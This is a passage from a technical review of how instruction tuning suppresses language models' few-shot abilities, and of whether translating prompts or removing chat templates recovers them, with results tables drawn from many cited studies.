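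They also tried to prevent the loss by adding a penalty for changing the signal during training. In this set of tests, Llama-2-7B-chat with examples scored 54.43 on the classification tasks before fine-tuning, 27.71 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 53.24 after fine-tuning with the penalty. It also learned the new tasks slightly better with the penalty. The method includes a second penalty that keeps the model's answers close to those its earlier version gives when guided by the function vector, so protecting the task signal may not account for the whole effect.

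These results support the claim that fine-tuning mainly disturbs the choice of task. They are less informative about whether the disturbance is greatest on prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data, because Jiang and colleagues compared tasks rather than ways of writing the same prompt. They found that performance on a test task fell more when its function vector was less like that of the training task. A prompt can look familiar and still call for an unfamiliar task, as the capitals prompt does, so this finding is consistent with the argument but doesn't confirm it.

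Nor can the two terms of the formula be completely separate. Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026), in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning*, analyse a toy model with two "experts", one for task A and one for task B, and a gate that divides each input between them. If the gate sends a share ε of task B's inputs to expert A, then further training on task B changes the two experts in the ratio

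(change to expert A) / (change to expert B) = ε / (1 − ε)

With ε at 2%, expert A receives one forty-ninth as much change as expert B. At 20% it receives a quarter as much, and training on task B overwrites the skill for task A at an appreciable rate. If training continues, a model that confuses the two tasks can therefore permanently lose an ability that fine-tuning had only suppressed. Wu and colleagues assume that earlier fine-tuning biases the gate in this way, citing a paper by Kotha and colleagues that shares an author with theirs. Their analysis works out what follows from the hypothesis but isn't independent evidence for it.

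### Why did mT5 fail on unfamiliar prompts?

The mT5 experiments are a problem for the argument, because the model gave true-or-false answers even to prompts unlike its training data. Wang and colleagues found that it did so on about 99% of translation prompts. In the worked example, where the odds start at 9 to 1 against the trained behaviour, reaching 99% would take an 891-fold shift. Under the argument, shifts should be small on unfamiliar prompts, so it can't explain this result unless fine-tuning can also change the odds on every prompt.

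In the example, the benefit of transforming the prompt depends heavily on how much of the shift is general. The 36-fold shift on ordinary prompts combined a factor of 2 for all prompts with a factor of 18 for familiar-looking ones only. If the general factor were 18 and the other factor 2, the transformed prompt would have odds of 9 to 18 and an overall accuracy of about 23%, barely better than the original prompt's 18%. If the whole shift were general, the transformed prompt would score 14%, and the user would do better to keep the original.

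Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how a general shift could arise. They studied the recall of facts rather than learning from examples. In their simplified model, each fact has a key, which is a list of numbers representing the question, and training on new facts moves the model's internal state for an old fact as follows:

movement of old fact = −average over new facts of (overlap of their keys × error on the new fact)

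"Error" here means the gradient of the training loss, which has a direction as well as a size. If all keys have a part in common, every new fact's key overlaps with every old one. If the new answers also come from one region of the vocabulary, the errors mostly point the same way and don't cancel. The model's answers to all the old questions then shift together towards the new answers, even though the old facts are still there. When Palit and colleagues drew the new answers from the whole vocabulary, this shared shift largely cancelled out and only gradual forgetting remained.

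Palit and colleagues found a similar effect in a pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B. After they fine-tuned it on facts about new people or products, it stopped recalling many facts it had known, even though the questions about the old facts varied in wording. They then took the change to each weight matrix and removed the single direction that accounted for most of it. Most of the lost facts came back, whereas removing a random direction of the same size had no such effect. So an ability can be suppressed for many different prompts at once, and recovering it may require changing the weights.

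Their formula also gives a more exact meaning to "further from the fine-tuning distribution", based on how much two prompts overlap inside the model. This may have little to do with how similar the prompts look to a reader. For instance, mT5 may have represented trivia and translation prompts much like true-or-false questions at the point where it began its answer. This is only a possible explanation, because Palit and colleagues didn't test mT5 or try changing the prompt.

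### Is mT5 a special case?

Perhaps mT5 collapsed because it had only one narrow task to learn. If so, the argument might still hold for most chatbots. Adding French translation to mT5's training had already preserved most of the model's ability to answer trivia. Wang and colleagues also tried putting a worked example in each prompt during this mixed training. Worked examples had been useless when the model trained on true-or-false questions alone, but with the mixed training they raised the score for summarizing WikiLingua articles from 0.72 to 4.33, close to the base model's 4.59. The score on XSum, the other summarization test, rose only to 1.82, less than a third of the base model's.

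Two tasks offer far less variety than an instruction-tuning dataset. Narrow training also doesn't always cause a collapse. According to *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, models fine-tuned on a single task can still follow a broad range of instructions, so something else about mT5 or its true-or-false training must have contributed.

A weaker possible explanation is that Wang and colleagues updated all the model's weights. Jiang and colleagues used LoRA instead and still saw the 19.6-point drop in Llama-2-7B-chat, while He and Hu updated all the weights of a base model during instruction tuning and found a modest loss at most. So a serious loss can occur without updating all the weights, and updating them all is not enough to cause a collapse. It may still make a loss worse, but establishing that would require comparing the two methods on the same model and data.

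mT5 may instead have learned to answer in a certain way regardless of the prompt. Transforming the prompt wouldn't fix that, because it can only stop behavior that something in the prompt triggers. Yang and colleagues provide some evidence for this possibility: after training on classification, their Llama-2-7B models typically failed at writing summaries or questions, even with worked examples in the prompt, while training on a writing task generally did little harm to classification.

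Differences in scoring may explain part of this gap. The classification tests compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels, so a model couldn't fail by writing something else, whereas the summary and question tests scored whatever the model wrote. Much of the damage may therefore have been to the format of the answers, which wouldn't show up in the classification scores. But training on Amazon reviews lowered accuracy on one classification test even with this scoring, so format can't be the only problem.

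The most direct test would be to transform the prompts given to the collapsed mT5 model itself. The model is multilingual and its true-or-false training data were in English, so translating the trivia prompts into Spanish should satisfy both conditions. If the model then gave real answers, its tendency to write "True" would depend on English prompts. If it still wrote "True", the shift would have reached Spanish as well, and translation could not undo it.

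## Does translating the prompt into another language work, and what does it cost?

Few studies have directly tested whether translating the prompt recovers few-shot ability. Apart from Kotha and colleagues' experiments, no published work seems to compare a fine-tuned model's few-shot accuracy in its fine-tuning language with its accuracy in a language absent from the fine-tuning data, using the base model as a control. The evidence for translation is therefore mostly indirect. It comes from studies of how much fine-tuning in one language changes a model's behaviour in others, and how much worse models do the same task in another language.

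### What can go wrong at each step

Each of the three steps, translating the prompt, running the model and translating the answer back, can add errors.

Translating the prompt may change the task. A prompt whose examples rewrite sentences in capital letters still works in French, but Chinese and Japanese have no capital letters, so the two lines of each pair become identical and the task becomes repeating a sentence. A model that follows these examples perfectly repeats the question, which translates back as "What is the capital of France?" in ordinary letters, so its answer is wrong even though it used the examples.

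Translation doesn't reliably preserve demands for capitalization, exact word counts or particular formatting, so Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Multilingual Bridges*, removed prompts with such demands before translating English training data into 44 languages. Translation may also alter text that should stay unchanged, such as computer code. To avoid this, a language model can translate only the ordinary prose, as described in *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025). Arbitrary labels can also stay in English, so that the answer doesn't need to be translated back.

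A language model used as the translator can also answer the prompt instead of translating it. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (Ponce and Etchegoyhen, 2025) used GPT-4 to help translate a set of English requests into French and Spanish, and GPT-4 sometimes made this mistake. With the capitals prompt, such a translator might replace the last line with "Paris" before the fine-tuned model sees it.

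The model may be worse at the task in the new language, and translating the answer back can change its wording, which matters if the scoring requires an exact phrase. *Beyond English* (Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, 2025) tested the opposite direction, translating prompts from other languages into English. One task was to copy the answer to a question from a passage. In Russian, GPT-3.5 scored 0.69 out of 1 with the best mixture of Russian and English, about four times its score with everything in English. The answers probably no longer matched the original passage after two translations, since GPT-3.5 is very unlikely to be four times worse at reading English than Russian.

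### The closest comparisons

Asai, Kudugunta and colleagues (2023), in *BUFFET*, tested base models and their instruction-tuned versions on tasks in 54 languages, with and without examples. These are average scores for the classification and question-answering tasks, on a smaller selection of the benchmark, with the instructions in English and any examples in the language of the task:

| Model | Without examples | With examples | Few-shot gain |
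|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (base) | 29.2 | 45.0 | 15.8 |
| BLOOMZ (BLOOM after instruction tuning) | 41.9 | 47.5 | 5.6 |
| mT5 (base) | 32.5 | 31.7 | −0.8 |
| mT0 (mT5 after instruction tuning) | 56.4 | 46.3 | −10.1 |

BLOOMZ gains less from examples than BLOOM does, mainly because its score without them is already higher. But on question answering, which was part of its instruction tuning, examples lowered its score from 83.2 to 65.8. Examples also lowered mT0's average by 10 points, although mT5, its base model, had shown almost no few-shot ability. Asai and colleagues suggest that both tuned models had overfitted to prompts without examples, since their training prompts contained none.

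Instruction-tuned models can make poor use of examples in languages other than English. This is only weak evidence against translation, because the fine-tuning data for BLOOMZ and mT0 covered many languages, so a prompt in Arabic or Vietnamese was not far from it.

Toukmaji and Flanigan (2025) came closer to the right experiment in *Prompt, Translate, Fine-Tune, Re-Initialize, or Instruction-Tune?* They further trained versions of three mainly English models, including Llama-2-7B, on Hausa, Kinyarwanda, Luganda, Burmese or Thai, then prompted the models with examples in those languages. The further-trained models usually did much worse than the originals and were less likely to answer with one of the labels given in the prompt.

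Toukmaji and Flanigan also tried translating the prompt into English and the answer back, the same procedure as conjugate prompting. This worked about as well as prompting in the original language, but they tried it only with models they had not trained further. The Hausa-trained model still needs to be tested with English prompts. If its few-shot ability returned, that would mean the training had suppressed it mainly on Hausa prompts.

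### Fine-tuning in one language changes behaviour in others

Instruction tuning transfers easily between languages, which is the main reason to doubt that translating a prompt takes it away from the fine-tuning distribution. In *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on 15,000 English instructions and tested it in other languages. Human judges rated the helpfulness of its answers 1.77 out of 2 in English and 1.35 on average in French, Portuguese and Russian. According to *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality* (2024), adding a few examples in other languages to the tuning data improves a model even in languages the data do not contain.

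This spread helps most users but makes conjugate prompting less effective. If English training makes a model answer French requests, it probably also makes the model more likely to write "Paris" after a French version of the capitals prompt.

Fine-tuning on less English data still affected the model's answers in other languages. When Chirkova and Nikoulina used only 1,000 English instructions, helpfulness in the other languages fell to 0.94, and the model often answered in the wrong language. Raising the learning rate, which makes each training step change the weights more, also led to more answers in the wrong language. The model had apparently learned to treat English as part of the answer format.

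Losses from fine-tuning can spread across languages, as skills can. In *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on worked solutions to mathematical problems, each version using solutions in only one language (English, Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic or Russian). On their measure of correctness for English problems, the released model scored 86.2%, the English-trained version scored 74.5%, and the other five scored between 73.7% and 76.2%. Training in another language therefore lowered the English score about as much as training in English did.

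Random variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the loss in Li and colleagues' experiment, which appeared in all six versions. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) found that changing only the random seed could move a fine-tuned model's score by 7.7 points, which is less than the loss Li and colleagues found. But Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured mathematical accuracy without examples in the prompt, and few-shot scores might vary by a different amount.

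Some side effects do depend on the language. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on all six languages at once, it became more likely to get stuck repeating itself in every language except English. The content of the training data matters too. *Exploring Continual Fine-Tuning for Enhancing Language Ability in Large Language Model* (2024) reports that later multilingual fine-tuning can lower a model's English ability, but that English improves when the earlier and later datasets contain similar instructions. Translation alone may therefore not take a prompt very far from the fine-tuning data.

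### Recent models often reason in English

Some parts of current models' training are more multilingual than others. Mofakhami and colleagues trained their own small model on about 4.9 million ordinary instruction examples in 67 languages. But many recent models also learn to write a reasoning trace, the working before the final answer, and most open datasets for this are entirely in English. The developers of many large open models do not disclose the mix of languages in their reasoning data.

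Li and colleagues gave the released Qwen3 models problems in Spanish, French and Arabic, with instructions in the same language. The 4-billion-parameter model reasoned in the requested language at most 0.1% of the time, and the 8-billion-parameter model never did. Both almost always reasoned in Chinese when the prompt was in Chinese. Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA on Greek questions and found no Greek reasoning in 1,000 traces.

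Translating the prompt into French may do little for a model that writes a long English passage before answering, because that passage resembles the text it saw in fine-tuning. If the passage restates the prompt's last line as a question to answer, the translation has not helped. This is an inference from how the models behave, since neither group tested whether the models followed examples.

Leaving the prompt in English and asking the model to reason in another language does not solve the problem. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to reason in Chinese, Spanish, French or Arabic, and it never did. If a model's reasoning can be switched off, that seems a better option, though the direct answers may be less accurate.

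### How much accuracy does another language cost?

Li and colleagues also translated the same 70 competition problems into ten languages. The table gives the percentage that each released model solved at least once in 16 attempts, for some of these languages:

| Language of the prompt | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| French | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| Swedish | 92.9 | 94.3 |
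| Russian | 85.7 | 91.4 |
| Tamil | 80.0 | 85.7 |
| Icelandic | 78.6 | 87.1 |
| Swahili | 54.3 | 70.0 |

Translating the problems into French or Swedish did not measurably lower these models' scores, but translating them into Swahili lowered the smaller model's score by almost 39 points. With only 70 problems, differences of a few points mean little. The figures probably understate how much worse the models do when working in another language, because allowing 16 attempts hides many failures and the models mostly reasoned in English. They measure how well a model understands a translated problem rather than how well it can do the whole task in that language.

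Translation might be worthwhile even with the loss in Swahili. In the earlier invented case, translation helped as long as the model got more than about 22% of the translated tasks right when it followed the examples. Reducing that case's 90% accuracy in the same proportion as Qwen3-4B's loss in Swahili would leave about 53%. But translation would also have to shift the model towards following the examples as strongly as the invented case assumed.

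A translated prompt can also use more tokens, because most models split other languages into smaller pieces than English. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that Greek took 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English in the models they tested. A prompt with room for 20 English examples might hold only eight or nine in Greek. Li and colleagues measured a 31% increase in tokens for Russian with Qwen3, and almost none for Chinese.

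### Translating only part of the prompt

Translating only part of the prompt might reduce these costs. Mondshine and colleagues tried up to 24 combinations per language, separately varying the language of the instruction, the examples, the text to work on and the answer. Some mixture of languages beat a fully English prompt in 92% of the languages they tested, and some mixture beat a prompt entirely in the original language in 90%. These figures overstate the advantage of mixing, because they compare the best of many prompts with a single fixed one on the same test questions.

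When the model had to copy an answer or a name from a text, it did better with the text and the examples in the original language. The language of the instruction usually mattered less. This suggests keeping the examples in the same language as the text.

Gupta, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *How and Where to Translate?*, started with English prompts that asked a model to pick the description matching a customer's request, which was in French or Hindi. They then translated different parts of the prompt into the customer's language. The table shows the resulting change in accuracy for French, as a percentage of each model's starting accuracy:

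| Model | Only the rules | Only the possible answers | Whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −13.6% | −7.3% | −32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +6.6% | −12.5% | −13.4% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | −2.3% | −2.3% | −9.0% |
| BLOOMZ-7B1 | +1.1% | +6.5% | +13.4% |

BLOOMZ's 13.4% improvement was a gain of only about 2.5 points, from 18.6% accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B, apparently the only base model here, lost the most, as one would expect if translation partly reversed the effects of fine-tuning in the tuned models. But in Hindi, translating the whole prompt lowered accuracy by 33.3% for Mistral-Nemo-Instruct and only 10.9% for Llama. The models also came from different families, and the prompts contained no worked examples, so the French result is weak evidence that translation recovers few-shot ability.

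Asai and colleagues provide a better control, because they translated the instructions for both BLOOM and BLOOMZ and kept the examples in the language of the task. Translating the English instructions lowered the average by nearly the same amount for both models, from 45.0 to 40.4 for BLOOM, the base model, and from 47.5 to 43.4 for BLOOMZ, the tuned model. If the English instructions had been suppressing BLOOMZ's ability to use its examples, translating them should have helped it, or at least hurt it clearly less than BLOOM.

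In conjugate prompting, translating only the instruction leaves most of a few-shot prompt in its familiar form. Translating only the final question might make the examples harder to follow. It seems best to translate the instruction, examples and question together, and leave only labels, code and other fixed strings unchanged.

### Where translation should still help

Translation looks least promising for the large chatbots of 2025 and 2026. They would lose little accuracy in French or Spanish, but their instruction tuning has probably changed their behaviour in those languages too. Ponce and Etchegoyhen found that the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and EuroLLM 9B averaged 4.45 out of 5 in English, and the same across English, French and Spanish. The base models, given the same requests without examples, averaged 3.62 in English and 3.30 across the three languages. A rarer language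 such as Swahili might be further from the tuning data, but the models are also worse at it.

Translating the prompt is more likely to work on a multilingual model fine-tuned briefly on a narrow English task, because French or Swedish could then be both familiar from pretraining and absent from the new data. The fine-tuning has to be short, because in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, a bilingual model that had trained on one language for long enough relearned the other almost as slowly as a model that had never seen it. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) also reports that small models fine-tuned on large datasets are the most likely to lose other languages.

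Translating the prompt may work best for a model fine-tuned on a less common language, such as Toukmaji and Flanigan's Hausa models. English is usually the language such a model knew best from pretraining, so translating the prompt into English might even make the task easier. But the damage from fine-tuning could have spread to English, as it did in Li and colleagues' experiment. *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) also shows that Mistral-7B, a mainly English model, lost much of its English ability after instruction tuning in Korean alone.

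## What happens when the chat template is removed and the prompt is written as text to continue?

A translated prompt may still resemble the fine-tuning data. Removing the chat template should make a prompt differ more from that data than translation does, because nearly all instruction-tuning prompts contain the template's markers.

The most careful test is the hidden-sentence experiment by Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one that fine-tuned mT5). Their paper is from November 2024, so its models are old, and the experiment measures retrieval from the prompt rather than learning from examples.

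### Finding a hidden sentence

Wang and colleagues compared eight open base models, from five families and with 7 to 27 billion weights, with the instruction-tuned versions that their developers had released. They hid one sentence in a long, irrelevant text and asked a question that the sentence answered. The original version of this test has line breaks around the hidden sentence, but they removed these to make the sentence harder to spot.

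They put the sentence at 20 different depths in texts of 20 different lengths, which makes 400 tests. The score is the recall:

recall = key words of the answer that appear in the output / all key words of the answer

Copying a sentence takes little skill in following instructions, so a base model can do it about as well as an instruction-tuned one. Copying is therefore a fairer way to compare the two than most tasks.

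Each instruction-tuned model was tested with and without its chat template, with a response prefix at the end of the prompt both times. A further round used the template without the prefix. The table shows recall for four of the eight models.

| Model | Base model | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template | Tuned, with template but no prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 92.5% |
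| Llama-2-13B | 98.9% | 96.1% | 91.5% | 92.8% |
| A model that accepts 32K tokens | 100% | 99.3% | 84.7% | 72.0% |
| A model that accepts 128K tokens | 86.9% | 98.2% | 95.6% | 94.8% |

The Llama-2 figures are averages over four prompt wordings, which is probably why they differ slightly from the 92.1% and 95.8% given earlier for Llama-2-13B-Chat.

Removing the template raised recall in all eight models, by 0.2 to 14.6 points. The smallest gain, in Llama-2-7B-Chat, is less than the variation between wordings, so removal had no measurable effect on that model. The 32K model gained the most and recovered almost all the recall it had lost, so fine-tuning had suppressed its retrieval rather than erased it.

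Llama-2-13B-Chat recovered a little under two-thirds of its loss. The rest of the ability may have been erased, or fine-tuning may have also changed how the model handles plain text. Instruction tuning had made the 128K model better at finding the sentence, but removing the template still improved its score by 2.5 points. A template can therefore lower performance even when fine-tuning has done no overall damage.

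### What the response prefix does

A response prefix makes a chat prompt more like a completion-style prompt. The chat template's markers remain, but the model starts in the middle of a sentence, and the most likely way to finish it is with words from earlier in the prompt.

With the template in place, the prefix raised the 32K model's recall from 72.0% to 84.7% and Llama-2-7B-Chat's from 92.5% to 99.2%. The template therefore affects Llama-2-7B-Chat unless the model has a prefix to continue. In another set of tests without the prefix, Llama-2-7B-Chat's recall was 82.6%. The prefix changed the other six models' recall by less than 1.5 points, and Llama-2-13B-Chat did slightly worse with it.

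For the 32K model, the effect of the template alone is the difference between 84.7% and 99.3%. The larger difference, between 72.0% and 99.3%, also includes the effect of a prefix, because in that comparison only the plain-text prompt had one.

### Does the template draw attention away from the prompt?

Wang and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning trains a model to rely less on the user's text, and that the template marks which tokens are the user's. They looked for signs of this in the attention heads. When a model computes its next token, each head divides its attention among the earlier tokens in shares that add up to 1.

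They measured these shares of attention in a middle layer, just before the model wrote the first token of its answer. In every model they measured, the user's text received a smaller share with the template than without it, and the words marked as the assistant's received a larger one. They excluded attention to the markers and rescaled the rest, so the drop in the user's share was not simply due to attention going to the markers.

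The drop in attention when the template is added is weaker evidence than it first seems, because the head measured for each prompt was the one that gave the user's text the most attention without the template. A head chosen for a high score under one condition will tend to score lower under another, whatever the change. Llama-3 and Gemma-2 also showed the drop on texts of up to 4,000 tokens, yet they found the hidden sentence every time. So a model can still find the relevant text when a head gives the user's text less attention.

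To test the idea more directly, Wang and colleagues kept the template and changed the attention by hand:

new share of a user token = old share / Z

new share of any other token = α × old share / Z

Here α is a number between 0 and 1, and dividing by Z makes the attention shares add up to 1 again. Suppose 60% of a head's attention goes to the user's text and 40% to everything else. With α at 0.5, the 40% shrinks to 20%, Z is 0.8, and the user's text ends up with 75%.

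They did this to one head in each layer of two Llama-2 chat models, trying six values of α and keeping the best one for each model. The table gives the results for Llama-2-13B-Chat. The answers to QuAC questions are in a passage, while DROP questions also require the model to count, sort or add up what it finds there.

| Test | With template | With template and changed attention | Without template |
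|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden sentence | 92.1% | 93.8% | 95.8% |
| QuAC | 18.6% | 19.0% | not reported |
| DROP | 46.2% | 45.8% | not reported |

Changing the attention recovered less than half of what removing the template did, even with the most favourable α. Llama-2-7B-Chat barely changed on any of the three tests. Wang and colleagues conclude that the change helps simple retrieval and harms more complex tasks. The benefit to retrieval is plausible, but the losses on DROP are under half a point, about the size of the gain on QuAC, so neither result means much. Wang and colleagues also accept that attention may not fully explain what the model has learned about the two roles.

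Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't account for a model that writes "Paris" in response to the capitals prompt. All seven lines of that prompt, including the examples and the closing question, are in the user's turn. If the template reduced attention to all of them equally, the examples would have the same weight relative to the question as before. Something else must make the model treat the last line as a request for a fact.

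### Training with an indicator token

If models learn to neglect the prompt because few training answers depend on it, then marking the answers that do should help. Wang and colleagues first needed a way to find them. They ran the training conversations through a small instruction-tuned model, TinyLlama, and gave each answer a score:

score = average over the answer's tokens of (largest share of attention that any one head gives to the user's text)

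An answer counted as dependent on its context if its score was above 0.6. By this measure, 10% of the answers in the ShareGPT dataset depended on their context, compared with 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM.

They then added a new special token, the indicator, to the user's message before each of these answers and fine-tuned base models on the result. At test time they added the indicator to every prompt. The table compares Llama-2-7B after ordinary fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with the indicator. SQuAD is another test of finding answers in a passage, and MT-Bench is a general test in which GPT-4 rates the model's answers out of 10.

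| Training data | Hidden sentence | SQuAD | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 33.8% → 70.1% | 76.8% → 79.1% | 6.5 → 5.7 |
| UltraChat | 98.5% → 97.3% | 83.8% → 85.8% | 5.7 → 5.8 |
| WizardLM | 73.8% → 92.5% | 82.9% → 83.1% | 5.8 → 6.2 |

The indicator more than doubled recall after training on ShareGPT but made the model's general answers somewhat worse. The hidden-sentence score fell slightly after training on UltraChat, where there was almost no loss to recover. Across three base models and three datasets, SQuAD scores rose in all nine cases, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. DROP scores rose in five cases, stayed the same in two and fell in two.

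The ordinary ShareGPT result also shows how much damage instruction tuning can do. The base model's recall on a similar test was about 99%, though with a response prefix, and recall after fine-tuning was 33.8%. Adding an indicator afterward can't restore the lost recall, because the model wasn't trained on that token. Like the soft prompt in the mT5 experiments, the indicator has to be present during fine-tuning.

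### From finding an example to following it

Finding the examples in a prompt may be easier than learning from them. With the capitals prompt, a model could repeat any of the seven lines and still answer "Paris". Most few-shot prompts are also much shorter than the texts in the hidden-sentence test, so a model that sometimes fails to find a sentence among thousands of tokens may have no trouble finding three examples. Better evidence has to come from prompts that contain examples.

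Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) ran some tests of this kind in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, while studying a method that skips or repeats layers inside a model. They wanted to be sure that any gain came from the method rather than from a badly written prompt. They gave six instruction-tuned models 10,000 mathematical problems, from school exercises to competition questions. The models had to give the answer directly, in a box, without showing any working.

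One of the prompts was plain text ending in "Answer:" for the model to continue. It included one worked example, the question "What is 1+1?" with the answer 2 in a box. Westerhoff and colleagues report that wrapping this prompt in the chat template, with no other change, lowered accuracy. Because only the template differs, this is the closest comparison here to a test of removing the template from a prompt with an example.

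The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved with several other ways of asking. In the fourth column, the example is an earlier exchange in which the user asks for 1+1 and the assistant gives the boxed answer.

| Model | Plain text, no example | Plain text, one example | Template, no example | Template, example as earlier turns | Template, prefix, no example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
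| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 16.3 | 19.3 | 2.0 | 13.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.1 | 22.6 | 22.1 | 21.6 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.7 | 37.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1 | 33.7 | 5.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.5 | 34.8 | 31.2 | 51.4 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 19.4 | 19.2 | 16.0 | 18.8 | 19.3 |

The prompts with the template have slightly different instructions from the plain ones, and a different program scored their answers. Small differences between the two groups of columns are therefore weak evidence about the template's effect.

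### Plain text without an example can do harm

With no example in the prompt, Qwen2.5-3B solved 22.1% of the problems when the chat template was used, but only 0.1% when the prompt was plain text. The drop came from formatting rather than a loss of arithmetic ability. In 99.5% of cases the model didn't put its answer in a box, so the scoring program found no answer to score. Qwen3-8B failed differently on the same plain-text prompt. The instruction showed the word "ANSWER" in a box to indicate where the answer should go, and the model copied that word in 44% of its answers.

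Adding one example to the prompt almost completely fixed both problems. This makes sense if a model without its template behaves more like a program that continues text, because a worked example narrows down the many continuations that an instruction alone allows. Removing the template is therefore much safer for a few-shot prompt than for one with no examples.

Not every model needs its chat template to handle a request without examples, though. In *CaLLM*, Celik, Vettoruzzo and Vanschoren (2026) tested Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B on eight tasks, from completing code to simplifying German text. They gave it no examples and replaced the template with plain headings that marked the instruction and the response. The model's average score was about 0.3 out of 1, and it did no better with its own template. Such headings are common in instruction data, so this prompt was less like ordinary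 pretraining text than a list of examples would be.

Plain text also has a practical drawback because the model may not stop after it answers. In the one-example tests, Westerhoff and colleagues expected some models to answer the question and then invent another problem with its own boxed answer. A program that scored the last box would then have graded the wrong answer, so they cut off each output after the first complete box. Completion-style prompts need a similar rule, such as stopping at the first line break.

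### Examples as earlier turns

A user who keeps the template can still present the examples as a conversation, with each example question in a user turn, each example answer in an assistant turn, and the real question last. If the template makes a model attend less to the user's text and more to the assistant's, this layout should work well, because it makes the example answers part of the assistant's text.

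In the tests with the 1+1 example, five of the six models did better with plain text, by 0.4 to 6.1 points. The sixth, Qwen3-32B, did far better with the example as earlier turns, mainly because more than a third of its plain-text answers had no box. Most of those answers hit a length limit first. Given the differences in wording and scoring, the gaps of a point or less in Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA-3.2-3B are effectively ties. The results don't support the idea that examples work better as turns, though they don't rule it out for examples that contain more information.

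The 1+1 example shows how to write an answer but not how to solve a competition problem. When the chat prompt already had a response prefix, which gets the model to use the right format, adding the example changed accuracy by only −1.1 to +0.6 points.

These tests show that a template can interfere with picking up an answer format from an example, but not whether it interferes with learning a task. To test that, one could use examples with arbitrary labels, as He and Hu did, and give an instruction-tuned model the same text with and without its template. Running the base model on the plain-text version would show how much few-shot ability there was to recover.

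### Larger sets of examples

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues used more informative examples in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026). They compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions on the GSM8K word problems, first with no examples and then with eight worked solutions in the prompt. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of a model's 20 answers was correct.

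| Model | Base, no examples | Base, eight examples | Tuned, no examples | Tuned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 83.3 | 84.8 | 85.8 |
| SmolLM-3B | 86.5 | 93.3 | 72.0 | 90.1 |
| Llama3-3B | 56.7 | 73.9 | 61.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7 | 93.0 | 67.9 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 96.2 | 67.0 | 97.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8 | 95.4 | 58.2 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 | 97.1 | 69.9 | 95.8 |
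| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 | 97.9 | 67.6 | 95.8 |

The few-shot gain was larger in the tuned version of every model, often by more than 20 points. Most of this difference comes from the scores without examples, which were much lower in the larger tuned models. With eight examples, the two versions scored within four points of each other in seven of the eight pairs.

Without examples, four tuned models ranging from 8 billion to a trillion weights all scored low, between 67% and 70%. That would be a strange coincidence if the scores reflected each model's mathematical ability. The tuned models had to write their reasoning and answers in JSON, while a small language model extracted the base models' answers from free text. Perhaps the examples mainly helped the tuned models meet this formatting requirement, much as the 1+1 example had done.

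The base models had another advantage: each of their 20 answers began with a different first token, so the answers could vary a good deal. The tuned models wrote their 20 answers with almost no randomness. Many of these were probably near copies of one another, so the tuned models had, in effect, fewer attempts at each problem. Even with this disadvantage, they nearly kept up once they had examples. On GSM8K, at least, there is little sign that the tuned models lost a few-shot ability that a change of prompt could restore.

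Munjal and colleagues got a different result on MedCalc, a set of medical calculations that is probably less like the data used for instruction tuning. Their table for the smaller base models contains rows that repeat, exactly or almost exactly, from one model to another. This suggests a copying error, so the four largest pairs are the safer ones to compare:

| Model | Base, no example | Base, one example | Tuned, no example | Tuned, one example |
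|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 70.1 | 79.1 | 60.2 | 76.2 |
| Llama3-70B | 51.7 | 61.6 | 44.9 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.0 | 79.0 | 65.8 | 74.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 76.2 | 89.4 | 70.1 | 74.8 |

Here the base model gained more from the example in three of the four pairs. With an example, the tuned Llama3-70B did slightly worse and its base model did almost ten points better, which widened the gap between them to 19 points. The base and tuned models produced their 20 answers differently, which may explain part of that gap. This difference is less likely to explain why the example helped only the base model, since each model used the same method with and without the example.

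Changing the prompt may well therefore recover Llama3-70B's few-shot ability on MedCalc. Munjal and colleagues did not compare the tuned models with and without their templates, so we can't tell from their results whether the template caused the loss.

### A tuned model without its template is not a base model

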